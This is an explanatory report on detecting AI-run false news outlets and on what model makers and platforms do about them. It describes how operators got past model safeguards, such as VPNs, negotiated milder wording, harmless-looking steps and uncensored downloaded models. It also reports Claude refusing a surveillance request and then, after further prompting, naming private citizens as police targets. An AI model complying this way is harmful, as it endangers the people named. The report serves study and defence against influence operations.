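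AI text is also harder to detect when it imitates a particular writer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The detectors caught almost all the ordinary AI text but missed 10 to 18 percent of the passages in which a model imitated a real author's style. The test covered blogs, fiction and scientific writing but not news. Misses were most common in scientific writing, while the miss rate for blogs ranged from 4 to 19 percent depending on the detector.

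Short posts give a detector much less text to analyse. Jabarian and Imas also tested texts of under 50 words but, judging by the error rates they report, only about nine per model were news items. Pangram missed two of the roughly nine by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed four.

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) studied posts written in the style of those on X, on subjects such as Brexit and abortion. GPTZero was about 95 percent accurate when GPT-4o wrote the posts from a simple description, but no better than chance when the researchers first trained the model further on real posts. Human readers were right 61 percent of the time about posts from the ordinary model and 54 percent of the time about posts from the further-trained one. The models date from 2024 and detectors have improved since, but a detector is still likely to be more useful on an outlet's articles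 than on its amplifier accounts' comments.

Detectors are also weaker outside English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that a free version of Pangram caught 36 percent of AI texts in other languages, while the commercial version caught 71 percent. Translation can also hide AI text. When Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) had a model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Pangram's scores fell, most of all in Vietnamese, one of the languages used by Falsos Amigos, the Chinese state television network's false sites.

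### Real newspapers use AI too

Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1 percent as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed the use of AI. Several of the researchers work at Pangram, but even if the true figure were half as high, undisclosed AI text would still be common in genuine local papers, which many false outlets imitate.

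Across the web as a whole, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. A false outlet can also pass a test for AI text by publishing human writing. Peace Data, the Russian-run site that recruited freelancers, published plenty of it.

An investigator can sometimes tell from a text which company's model wrote it, and so which company to alert. In tests by Desai and colleagues, two models identified the right company for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, the best result was 35 percent, and the models usually mistook text by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for Claude's. The method is therefore least reliable for many of the models that an operator could download and run privately.

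### Why a good test can produce bad accusations

Suppose that 1 percent of outlets are false, and that a test catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones. Among 10,000 outlets, 100 are false and the test catches 95. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 genuine outlets. Only 95 of the 194 flags are right, or about 49 percent. In proportions,

0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099) = 0.0095 / 0.0194 ≈ 0.49.

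The flags are unreliable because genuine outlets outnumber false ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of genuine outlets produces many mistakes. A test that caught every false outlet would raise the share of flagged outlets that are false to only 50 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 91 percent.

The proportion of false outlets among those tested matters just as much. If an investigator tests only outlets that already look suspicious, and 30 percent of those are false, the original test's flags are right 98 percent of the time. The same test can therefore be reliable enough to check a tip but not to scan the whole web.

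The example assumes that the test detects false outlets, but a text detector only detects AI-written text. Suppose every false outlet uses AI and so do 9 percent of genuine ones, a rough guide taken from the newspaper study's figure for articles. A detector that identified AI-written text perfectly would then flag all 100 false outlets and 891 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about one in ten flagged outlets would be false.

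### Judging many articles together

An investigator can judge more reliably whether a language model wrote an outlet's text by testing several of its articles. A system built by He and Govindan scores 15 pages from a site with Binoculars and classifies the site from the spread of scores. They tested it on websites archived in 2014 and on copies of such sites with the main text replaced by language model output.

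With one page per site, the system wrongly flagged 0.70 percent of the human sites and missed 15.2 percent of the AI ones. With 15 pages, it wrongly flagged 0.12 percent and missed 1.5 percent. Most of the improvement came from the first five pages. These error rates are close to the worst from 30 trials, so a typical result was slightly better.

The gain would be larger if the detector's errors on each page were independent. With a 15 percent chance of missing each page, a majority vote over 15 pages would then miss fewer than one site in 1,000. The comparison is loose because the method He and Govindan used to combine scores was different, but a detector does tend to miss pages from the same site together, because they share a subject, a template and often a model.

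Visokay and colleagues set the free Pangram model's threshold to flag 1 percent of human text in English. On real web pages from before 2022, the model flagged 4.5 percent of those entirely in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered within websites, apparently because repeated page elements set off the detector. An investigator who tests more pages from a bilingual local paper could therefore become more confident that its human-written text came from AI.

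New models cause the opposite problem. In September 2026, the website-building company Wix overhauled its AI site builder. He and Govindan made 67 sites with the new version, and their system recognised none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Checking more pages couldn't help, because Binoculars failed in the same way on all of them. Pangram did recognise the new sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

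A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the base-rate example, the first test wrongly flags 99 genuine outlets. If a second, equally good test has unrelated errors, it will flag only about one of those 99, and 99 percent of the outlets flagged by both tests will be false. If half of the 99 have a template that causes the second test to flag them too, that share drops to about 65 percent.

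Visokay and colleagues measured how much the errors of different AI-text detectors overlap. The free Pangram model and Binoculars, which work differently, made almost unrelated errors on human-written pages. The errors of the free and commercial versions of Pangram were much more closely related. On one set of AI texts, the commercial version missed 36 percent of the texts the free one had missed, but only 4 percent of those the free one had caught. An investigator who treated agreement between the two versions as independent confirmation would be overconfident.

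### What an account's behaviour shows

An account's creation date, posting times, profile photo and name changes can reveal automation or a false identity. For instance, an account that posts at every hour of the day for months probably isn't run by one person posting manually.

Automated posting is weaker evidence of a false account for news outlets than for individuals. A genuine newspaper may use software to post every headline as soon as it appears, and its readers would expect this. A bot detector could correctly label the newspaper's account as automated, but the label would not show who owns it.

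Accounts written by language models may also escape detectors built for older bots. Ng and Carley ran a standard bot detector on the accounts they had generated for their fictional song contest. The accounts scored 0.36 on average, where 1 means certainly a bot. Scores varied widely, so some accounts looked clearly automated and others human. The detector relies partly on emotional language and other habits of older bots, which the generated posts mostly lacked.

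Another approach compares an account's current behaviour with its past behaviour. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) treats a change as possible evidence of manipulation, partly because coordinated accounts now adjust their timing and language to resemble genuine communities. If an account posts about football in Portuguese for five years and then switches to Congolese mining policy in French, somebody may have bought or stolen it. But real owners also change their interests, and a newspaper's account can change abruptly when the newspaper is sold.

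### Turning shared behaviour into a network

A group of accounts may look unusual even when each account looks ordinary. To find such a group, researchers first list each account's actions, such as posting a particular link. They then connect any two accounts that took the same action within a short period.

Common actions are poor evidence that accounts are connected, because thousands of unrelated people may share the same BBC story. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of research on online deception, describes a standard correction that gives rare actions more weight. If *N* is the number of accounts and *n* the number that took an action, the weight is usually log(N/n). Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 of them shared gets a weight of 0.7, and one that only five shared gets 7.6.

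Busy accounts also match more often by chance. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, a study of Telegram channels, therefore adjusted for how much each channel posts:

wᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / √(nᵢnⱼ),

where *cᵢⱼ* is the number of matching pairs of posts from channels *i* and *j*, and *nᵢ* and *nⱼ* are the channels' total numbers of original posts. Two small channels with 100 posts each and 25 matches score 0.25. Two large news channels with 2,500 posts each and 100 matches score only 0.04, although they matched four times as often. A channel's suspicion score is the sum of its five strongest connections.

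Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested this on real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran. Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers, so they resemble news outlets more than personal accounts do. The researchers added groups of 5 to 20 invented channels to the data. A language model wrote their posts, which mixed everyday news with a fictional story that the whole group promoted.

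Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random campaign channel above a random genuine one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Matching identical text scored 1 when the channels copied each other, but between 0.36 and 0.53 when the model reworded the story for each channel. Matching posting times or shared links also worked only when the campaign left that trace. Comparing overlapping words and phrases was more reliable, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 for most reworded campaigns.

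The best method compared the meaning of posts. Software turned each post into a list of numbers that represented its content, so that a sentence and its paraphrase or translation had similar numbers. The method found every campaign whose channels each promoted the story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel promoted a vague story once a day, the score was still high, at 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. The rest were genuine channels that happened to resemble each other, which is another example of the base-rate problem.

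The errors were also politically uneven. When the threshold was low enough to catch 80 percent of the channels in the hardest campaign, the method wrongly flagged 17 percent of genuine channels. The rate was 30 percent for channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 2 percent for Palestinian and Arab channels, and zero for Israeli ones. In a different test, during the war between Israel and Iran, the detector that compared words flagged more than 60 percent of the Israeli channels. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but it seems clear that the errors occur because channels that relay the same agencies or official statements look alike.

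Every day, real news organisations publish similar articles simultaneously. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the general point that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. An investigator has to look for similarity that shared owners and news agencies don't explain, as with the LKM sites' simultaneous articles about Congo.

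Detection may become harder as genuine outlets use AI more. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated their test on a simulated Telegram, where language models wrote the genuine channels' posts too. By the researchers' measure, these simulated genuine channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones, and every detector failed. Real outlets are unlikely to become that uniform because they have different reporters and sources, but the method works only if their posts remain distinct from one another.

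### Evidence from the website

A website's technical details can help identify a false outlet even if it rewords its articles. Public records usually show when the domain was registered and through which company, although the buyer's name is often hidden. Public logs of security certificates can reveal a lookalike domain soon after it is set up. The page's code may contain an advertising or analytics account number that also appears on other sites.

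An advertising number is strong evidence because it determines who receives the money. Of the 2,093 sites with such numbers or similar sales codes that He and Govindan checked, 256 shared one with at least one other site. The largest group was 18 sites filled with AI text, which had more than 290,000 posts between them and all paid into one Google advertising account.

Unusual software can also connect sites. Another 32 sites had identical code and carried no advertising, so their purpose was not obvious. Their articles linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to site owners who want a higher search ranking. A text detector could have identified the articles as AI-generated but not shown their purpose.

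Shared infrastructure can also mislead, because thousands of unrelated sites can share a network address or a popular design. Of the 270 groups of AI-filled sites with matching software that He and Govindan found, 93 also matched sites whose text was not mainly AI-generated. Even a shared advertising account shows only common ownership, and a legitimate newspaper chain may use one account for all its titles. Common ownership becomes suspicious when the sites claim to be independent of each other.

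An old domain can have a new owner, so its age is weak evidence that an outlet is genuine. He and Govindan found sites filled with AI-generated content at addresses previously owned by others, including one that the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, used in 1997. Investigators should therefore check archived copies of the pages as well as the registration date. A sudden change of subject after years without activity suggests a new owner, though that owner may be honest.

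### Do the newsroom and its reporters exist?

The most direct way to detect a false outlet is to check whether its staff and address are real. An investigator can look for the publisher in a company register, visit or phone the address, and ask the local council or football club whether it has ever dealt with the named reporter. People remember real local journalists and have emails from them, which an operator can't easily fake from abroad.

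The number of articles under a byline can be enough to raise doubts. Each of the 18 sites with the shared advertising account credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. A person writing five posts a day, every day, would need more than four and a half years to produce the 8,358 credited to the least prolific of these authors, and over 14 years to match the most prolific.

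A generated portrait is weaker evidence on its own, since a real writer may use one for privacy. A small genuine paper may have no office, and a reporter who covers organised crime has good reason to hide an address. But real names don't make an outlet honest, as Radio Lengo Songo and the Burke Institute showed. Investigators have to confirm that the people exist and work for the outlet, and find out who pays them.

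Language models can also identify some human writers from their style. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. This could reveal a known propagandist writing under an invented name, but it could just as easily expose a dissident. A model's failure to recognise a byline doesn't prove that the writer is invented, because models also fail to recognise real people who have published little. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 short stories by authors unfamiliar to it.

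### Signed files and publisher lists

Detection means looking for signs of deception, whereas provenance systems let honest publishers prove where their material came from. The best-known provenance system is Content Credentials, a technical standard that camera makers, software companies and news organisations developed together.

When a photographer or publisher creates a file, their software adds a record of who made it, when and with which tools. The software also calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key. A reader's software can check the signature with a matching public key, which a certificate links to a named person or organisation. If anyone has changed the file since it was signed, its hash no longer matches the signed one.

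A valid credential shows that the holder of a certain key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that a caption is true or that a scene wasn't staged. Its reliability depends on the checks behind the certificate, and a false outlet could obtain a certificate for a real company with an uninformative name. A missing credential is even weaker evidence, because most genuine material has none and a screenshot or an upload to social media often removes it.

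Software can use machine-readable lists to check a publisher's identity rather than individual files. In one system, trust.txt, a publisher puts a text file at a standard address on its website. The file lists the publisher's other sites, its social media accounts and the associations it belongs to. Each association publishes a list of its members, so software can check that the publisher and the association list each other.

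Such lists are most useful against imitations. Someone running a fake copy of a newspaper can claim a connection to the real one, but the real publisher's file won't list the copy. An invented outlet can publish an accurate file that connects its own website to its own X account. Only membership of an association that checks its members would add much evidence that the outlet is genuine, and many small genuine papers belong to no such association. Neither system shows who commissioned an article or what its writer left out.

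### Who can see the evidence

The evidence is spread across organisations that rarely see each other's part of it.

| Evidence | Model maker | Platform | Outside researcher | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Sees them for models it hosts | Doesn't see them | Sees them only if the operator leaks them | Doesn't see them |
| Log-in locations, devices and payments | Sees them for its own customers | Sees them for its own users | Sees only what a platform displays | Sees only what a platform displays |
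| Posts, shares and timing | Sees what is public | Sees everything on its own service | Sees what the platform makes available | Sees one account or feed at a time |
| Audience | Relies on others' data | Can measure real views | Usually sees public counts | Sees public counts |
| Website code and domain records | Public | Public | Public, and easy to search in bulk | Public, but takes some skill to read |
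| Staff and address | Can check | Can check | Can check, often with local help | Can phone or visit |

A platform can connect accounts that share a device, even if their posts are reworded, but it doesn't know what the operator asked a model to do. Sharing evidence helps fill such gaps, and Anthropic says it passed intelligence from its cases to authorities and other companies where appropriate. Local readers may be able to spot a false outlet without any of this technology, for example by noticing that its address is a car park.

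Outside researchers can check the companies' claims, but their access to data is uneven. Websites are the easiest to study. He and Govindan used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as did Visokay and colleagues. Telegram lets researchers collect messages from public channels, which is how Antonakaki and Ioannidis obtained more than a million. But Telegram doesn't publish data on the accounts it removes, so researchers have few confirmed campaigns to test a detector on.

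X has become harder to study because in 2023 it began charging academics for access to large numbers of posts, which had been free. Dawkins and colleagues relied on collections from before the change, and all their human posts date from before March 2022. Such collections predate ChatGPT, so they are useful as samples of human writing but can't show how AI-written accounts behave now. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many journalists used to follow public posts. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and nonprofit researchers but not to most newsrooms.

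In law, researchers have the widest access to platform data in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that isn't public, which could include how often a platform recommended a false outlet's posts. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study serious risks within the EU. A team investigating French-run outlets aimed at Congolese readers might struggle to meet the last condition.

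Researchers with a legal right to platform data don't always get it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Applications for non-public data also take months, while the operator of LKM's network registered all its domains in ten weeks. This access is therefore more useful for explaining how an exposed network spread than for catching a new one.

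## What can the companies that make the models do?

A company that hosts a model can forbid some uses, train the model to refuse them, scan requests automatically, investigate suspicious customers, ban them and warn other companies. If an operator downloads a model instead, only the trained refusals remain, and people can remove those, as they did to make the "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 that CopyCop reportedly uses.

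### From the rules to the ban

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political discourse and misleading information about voting among the uses the company forbids. Anthropic also bans coordinated inauthentic behaviour. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but operators in all three countries have used VPNs to get round this. A policy restrains only the customers who obey it, but it gives the company grounds to ban the others.

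The next safeguard is training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining some requests and helping with others. This changes the token probabilities in the earlier formula, so that after a request for a false polling date, the model is more likely to begin a refusal than an article. The model responds to the text it receives and doesn't look up the request in the policy, so the same request in different words can get a different response.

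Anthropic also adds standing instructions to every conversation on its own website. The safety instructions among them made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better, according to the system card (a report on a new model's tests) that Anthropic published in July 2026. Software that calls the model directly doesn't receive the website's instructions. The Bangladeshi operator's script called the model directly, so it would have bypassed this safeguard.

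Classifiers are programs that scan for signs of a violation. They have the same base-rate problem as text detectors, so when one raises an alarm, companies should often review the account more closely rather than block the conversation.

Investigators can then examine everything an account has asked for and look for similar accounts. Anthropic says it found two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through internal detections, five through its own investigations and two through outside tips. These categories probably overlap, since a detection can start an investigation, but they suggest automatic scanning alone doesn't find most operations.

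When investigators confirm an operation, the company bans the accounts and adjusts its detection systems. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try to return, so it built ways to detect that operator's methods.

The last step is to share indicators, such as domain names and account handles, with platforms and other companies. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes an early success, in which the company banned Iranian accounts that wrote articles for five websites and comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI shared its findings, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to an Iranian network. AI companies also warn each other. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

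### Why a company may see an operation early

A model maker may see an operation's planning, choice of targets and first drafts, while platforms can see its posts only after they are published. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform aimed at people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The customer had also prepared more than 255 invented social media accounts, apparently for later use. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and didn't think anyone had used the accounts yet, so platforms would have had no posts to find.

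The company can't see what happens to an article after the model returns the text, because the operator's own software puts it on a website or schedules the post. The company receives no information from that software about who reads the article. Sometimes operators give the model the results themselves, as the people behind Dark Clark did in their reports to a superior.

### Requests that look like ordinary editing

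Suppose the person behind the *Tarnbridge Watchman* gives a model the five facts about bus fares and asks for a short article in the paper's house style, written for readers who oppose council spending. A sub-editor at a real newspaper with those politics could send the same request. The article need not contain anything false. The operator deceives readers by presenting it as the work of a real newsroom, and the model usually can't check whether the *Watchman* has one.

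A company can't solve this by banning slanted writing, because columnists, campaigners and press officers openly write that way for a living. When Kennedy and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Grok 4 for partisan news summaries, the models mostly wrote them, and had no good reason to refuse.

The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, for political posts and for marketing retail brands. The Malaysian platform was disguised as a tool for fighting disinformation, which would have made some of its programming requests look legitimate.

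OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign in which Chinese operators posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds and had ChatGPT write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. One request drew on reporting by a legitimate regional newspaper. Many Americans sincerely blame data centres too, so a model couldn't identify the operation from that opinion alone.

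Other requests contain stronger clues. The Burke Institute's promoters told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian, and the Malaysian operator had Claude remove the names of state news agencies. A single request like this may still be innocent, since many people who write in a second language want to sound like native speakers. An innocent explanation is much less likely when one customer requests articles for dozens of supposedly independent papers, under invented bylines, with the same story slanted left for one and right for another.

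For this reason, investigators learn more from an account's history than from any one message. If each request has an independent chance *d* of raising an alarm, the chance that *n* requests raise none is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If *d* is one in 1,000, an operator who sends 50 requests has a 95 percent chance of going undetected, and one who sends 8,913, the number of articles LKM published, has a chance of about one in 7,500. The operator's real odds are better, because LKM's requests all had the same form and a classifier that missed one would probably miss most of the others. But an investigator who sees thousands of requests in the same unusual format can treat the repetition as evidence.

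### How the models performed in tests

In April 2026, Anthropic published scores for two of its models on two tests of election-related misuse. Each score is the share of responses that Anthropic judged appropriate.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate | 99.8% | 100% |
| Simulated conversations that imitate the steps of an influence operation | 90% | 94% |

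The harmful prompts included attempts to get election misinformation, and the legitimate ones included requests for campaign material. A model that refused every prompt, or none, would score 50 percent. Sonnet's score corresponds to one inappropriate response in 600. Opus made no mistakes, but the test had only 300 harmful prompts, so its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1 percent.

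The conversations were harder, probably because an operator can divide a deceptive project into steps that each look harmless. A 6 percent failure rate is more serious than it sounds, because an operator can try again. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 accounts. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of success, one attempt from each of 29 accounts would give an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt would also give the company another chance to notice. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations it ran, so the gap between the two models could be due to chance.

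Before releasing Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test's design, describes a simulated social media platform with moderation and other obstacles. In one scenario, the model had to run a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting.

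With their normal training and safeguards, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic then removed the safeguards to test what the models could do. Only the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic concluded that even they would need substantial human direction. Safeguards were still needed to stop these two from doing much of the work, whereas the older models lacked the ability to do it.

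Results have not improved steadily in the models Anthropic has released since. Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new set of conversations about elections. But Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests of all kinds somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did, although it performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

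Anthropic designed these tests and ran them on its own models. Its examples of harmful requests are also easier to recognise than LKM's rewrites, which would have looked more like the legitimate half of the 600 prompts. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model refuses openly deceptive requests, but weak evidence that it would stop a fake news outlet.

The small models that Olejnik tested never refused a request. Olejnik asked them for partisan comments rather than election misinformation, so the results don't show that they would agree to everything Claude refuses. But the results suggest that refusals wouldn't stop someone from running a partisan persona on a private machine.

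### What the models refused in real operations

In the exposed operations, models tended to refuse requests that would harm a particular person but complete the routine writing. One operator wanted Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, to provoke security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, for the accounts that also posted about data centres.

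In Malaysia, Claude identified one of the invented dossiers as material for political defamation and objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same result.

The refusal probably achieved more in the Central African Republic than in Malaysia. A story that names nobody is still propaganda, but it is less likely to get a particular person arrested or killed. The milder wording in Malaysia made much less difference, because software for managing fake accounts works the same way whatever its builder calls it.

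Anthropic's surveillance cases include more serious failures. Claude refused a Chinese user's request for a report on people the state considered a threat to stability, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In another case, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

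These examples can't show how often refusals work. If a refusal makes an operator give up, there may be no operation left to expose.

### Where operators go after a refusal or a ban

A banned operator can open a new account, as Stop News did, or switch to another company's models, as the actor behind A2Z did. It can also download a model. Some operators use several companies' models from the start, so losing one account may interrupt only part of their work.

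Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some actors had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement created too much friction (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). He was discussing surveillance rather than false news. In Mali, a consultant for the security authorities used Claude to build a system for collecting data from mobile phone operators, and the government eventually ran it locally with other models.

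An influence operation may also go ahead after a model refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a much larger programme with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the programme's own machines.

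But operators don't always move to private models, even when they have an obvious motive. The Chinese operators behind the data centre posts used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, although they could have downloaded a Chinese model. OpenAI says it can't determine why. The operators may have found ChatGPT more convenient or better at American English.

### Do safeguards only move the problem?

The argument that safeguards only move misuse elsewhere is most convincing for ordinary articles. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, small models wrote political messages almost as persuasive as those of the largest models, and CopyCop has filled hundreds of sites without a hosted model. If Claude had refused to write for LKM, the agency could probably have found another model quickly and produced similar articles.

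Difficult work is harder to move to a downloadable model. The Malaysian operator relied on Claude to build its dashboards and voter-targeting system, which is much more demanding than rewriting a news story. Smaller models struggled to write suitable campaign posts in the simulations by Orlando and colleagues. Losing access to the strongest models therefore especially hinders operators who are building software or trying to automate a whole campaign, at least until downloadable models become good enough. Running a model privately also takes hardware and someone to maintain it, which a state can afford more easily than one person working alone.

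The better argument for safeguards is that they expose operators. OpenAI began its investigation of the Burke Institute with AI-written social media posts, which led it to the institute's website, its copied articles and a group of Telegram channels. ChatGPT had not written the website's articles, so a search for the model's own text would have missed most of the operation. The Chinese status reports were also revealing, although the refusal itself apparently achieved little.

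A company that bans an account at the first suspicious request may stop some articles but learn too little to expose the network behind them. If it waits to collect evidence, the operator can keep publishing. Waiting is easier to justify when an outlet has hardly any readers than when someone is preparing a false accusation that could get a person arrested.

On this evidence, safeguards probably do little to reduce the total number of slanted articles, but they make some of the most harmful material harder to get and give investigators information they would otherwise lack. Investigators may get less of this information as operators read the companies' reports and learn how others were detected. If operators then switch to running models on their own computers, platforms will have to identify their networks from the accounts and posts alone.

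## What can social media platforms do, and what has been tested?

A platform can act against an outlet without knowing who wrote its articles. It can remove the outlet's accounts, recommend their posts to fewer people, label the posts or tell readers more about who runs them. Most rules that apply to false outlets concern how accounts behave and whom they claim to represent, and relatively few depend on whether a post is true.

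### Which rule does an invented outlet break?

Suppose the *Tarnbridge Watchman* opens an account on each of the main platforms. It claims to be run by local journalists, but a political consultancy in another country owns it and writes everything. It doesn't imitate a real newspaper or publish anything provably false.

Bans on impersonation don't help against invented news outlets. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* applies to channels that copy an existing person, organisation or channel, for example by using a similar name or colour scheme. A fake *Bild* would break this policy, but the *Watchman* wouldn't because it doesn't copy an existing outlet.

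Rules against false identities fit better. Meta bans using inauthentic accounts and pages to deceive people about the identity or origin of the organisation they represent, and the *Watchman* deceives its readers about both. If the consultancy also disguises its accounts to avoid detection, the operation could count as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta would then call it foreign interference, because the operators and their audience are in different countries. Meta can also act under its *Authentic Identity Representation* policy against a misleading profile that doesn't copy anyone. The signs it considers include a false location, misleading biographical details and stock photos.

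An earlier version of Meta's main rule also banned deceiving people about a page's purpose, its popularity, and who owned or controlled it. Suppose instead that a real Tarnbridge resident runs the *Watchman* under their own name but secretly takes money and instructions from a property developer. The page would mislead readers about who controls it, but not about its identity or origin. The old wording clearly covered this case, but the current wording may not. Meta's matching rule for advertisers, *Inauthentic behaviour*, still mentions the purpose and popularity of content.

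X's *Authenticity* (2025) requires accounts to be "transparent as to their source, identity, and popularity". It bans invented identities used to deceive others, including those with AI-generated profile photos. One user may run up to ten accounts for different purposes, but the accounts may not post near-identical material or promote each other. The French agency LKM's outlet and commenting accounts would have broken every part of this rule.

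X allows one owner to post the same material in several languages, as an international brand might, so posting translations is not in itself a violation. The accounts that promoted CGTN's false sites would have broken the rule by hiding their source, whatever language they used.

TikTok has described the offence most directly. Its *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) banned "Presenting as a person or entity that does not exist" with a demonstrated intent to mislead. It also banned attempts to sway public opinion while misleading people about an account's identity, origin, operating location, popularity or purpose. TikTok (2024) defined covert influence operations as networks of accounts that work together to mislead people and influence public discussion. The company has since revised its guidelines, and the latest version took effect on 24 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which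 tracks changes to companies' terms.

Google's rules cover websites as well as accounts. Its *Deceptive practices* policy forbids publishers from coordinating with other sites while concealing their identity, if the content concerns politics or social issues. It also forbids them from directing such content at another country while hiding where they are based. The *Watchman* would break the second rule even if it had only one website and all its articles were accurate.

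A platform would have few grounds for acting against the *Watchman* if it invented no reporters, used no amplifier accounts and only withheld its owner's name. X expressly allows pseudonymous accounts, and a ban on unnamed owners would also catch local bloggers who have good reasons for privacy. In practice, platforms usually need evidence that an outlet has lied about who it is.

### Automation and AI labels

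None of these companies bans all automation. X requires automated accounts to comply with its rules for developers, and TikTok's 2024 guidelines banned automation that registers or operates accounts in bulk. A real newspaper can therefore use software to post its headlines.

Rules on labelling AI content mostly leave out text. Meta may require a label on photorealistic video and realistic audio, including a reel with a realistic AI voiceover, but not on images. TikTok's 2024 rule covered realistic images, video and audio. It required a label on the AI newsreader in the Stop News videos, but would not have required one on a post linking to an LKM article.

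Instagram has tested an "AI creator" label for whole accounts, which would suit an AI-written outlet better. But the label is voluntary (Hypebeast, *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*), so an operator pretending to have a newsroom won't use it.

### What a tick or a location shows

Readers often take a tick beside an account's name to mean that somebody has checked the account. On X, a blue tick mainly shows that the account's owner pays for a subscription, so a fake outlet can buy one. Meta also sells verification but asks for identity documents, which connect the account to a real person or business but don't show who is paying them. The people who represented the Burke Institute at conferences could perhaps have passed this check.

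Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets an organisation use its own web address as its account name. This proves that whoever runs the account also controls the website. It works well for readers who know the right address, but the owner of a lookalike address such as washingtonpost.pm could pass the same check.

Since 2025 Bluesky has also given out ticks itself and let selected organisations, called trusted verifiers, do the same. A newspaper with this status can confirm which accounts belong to its reporters, which makes it harder for someone to pose as one of them. Readers can see who verified an account, but they still have to decide whether to trust that organisation, and a tick from a careless or hacked verifier would look just as reassuring. A tick also doesn't show that the account's reporting is accurate.

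In November 2025, X began showing where accounts are based. It also shows when an account was created, how many times its username has changed and which app store the user connects through, according to NDTV. Users can show a region instead of a country but can't switch the location off, Social Media Today reported.

Axios (2025) soon used the panel to find that an account promising insight into the work of Tom Homan, the US border czar, seemed to be based in Eastern Europe, and that a fan page for Ivanka Trump appeared to connect through Nigeria's app store. The same information would have exposed LKM's American outlets if their accounts had shown France as their location, but it would not have helped with LKM's French outlets, or with the Bangladeshi operator's videos for Bangladeshi viewers if they had been posted on X.

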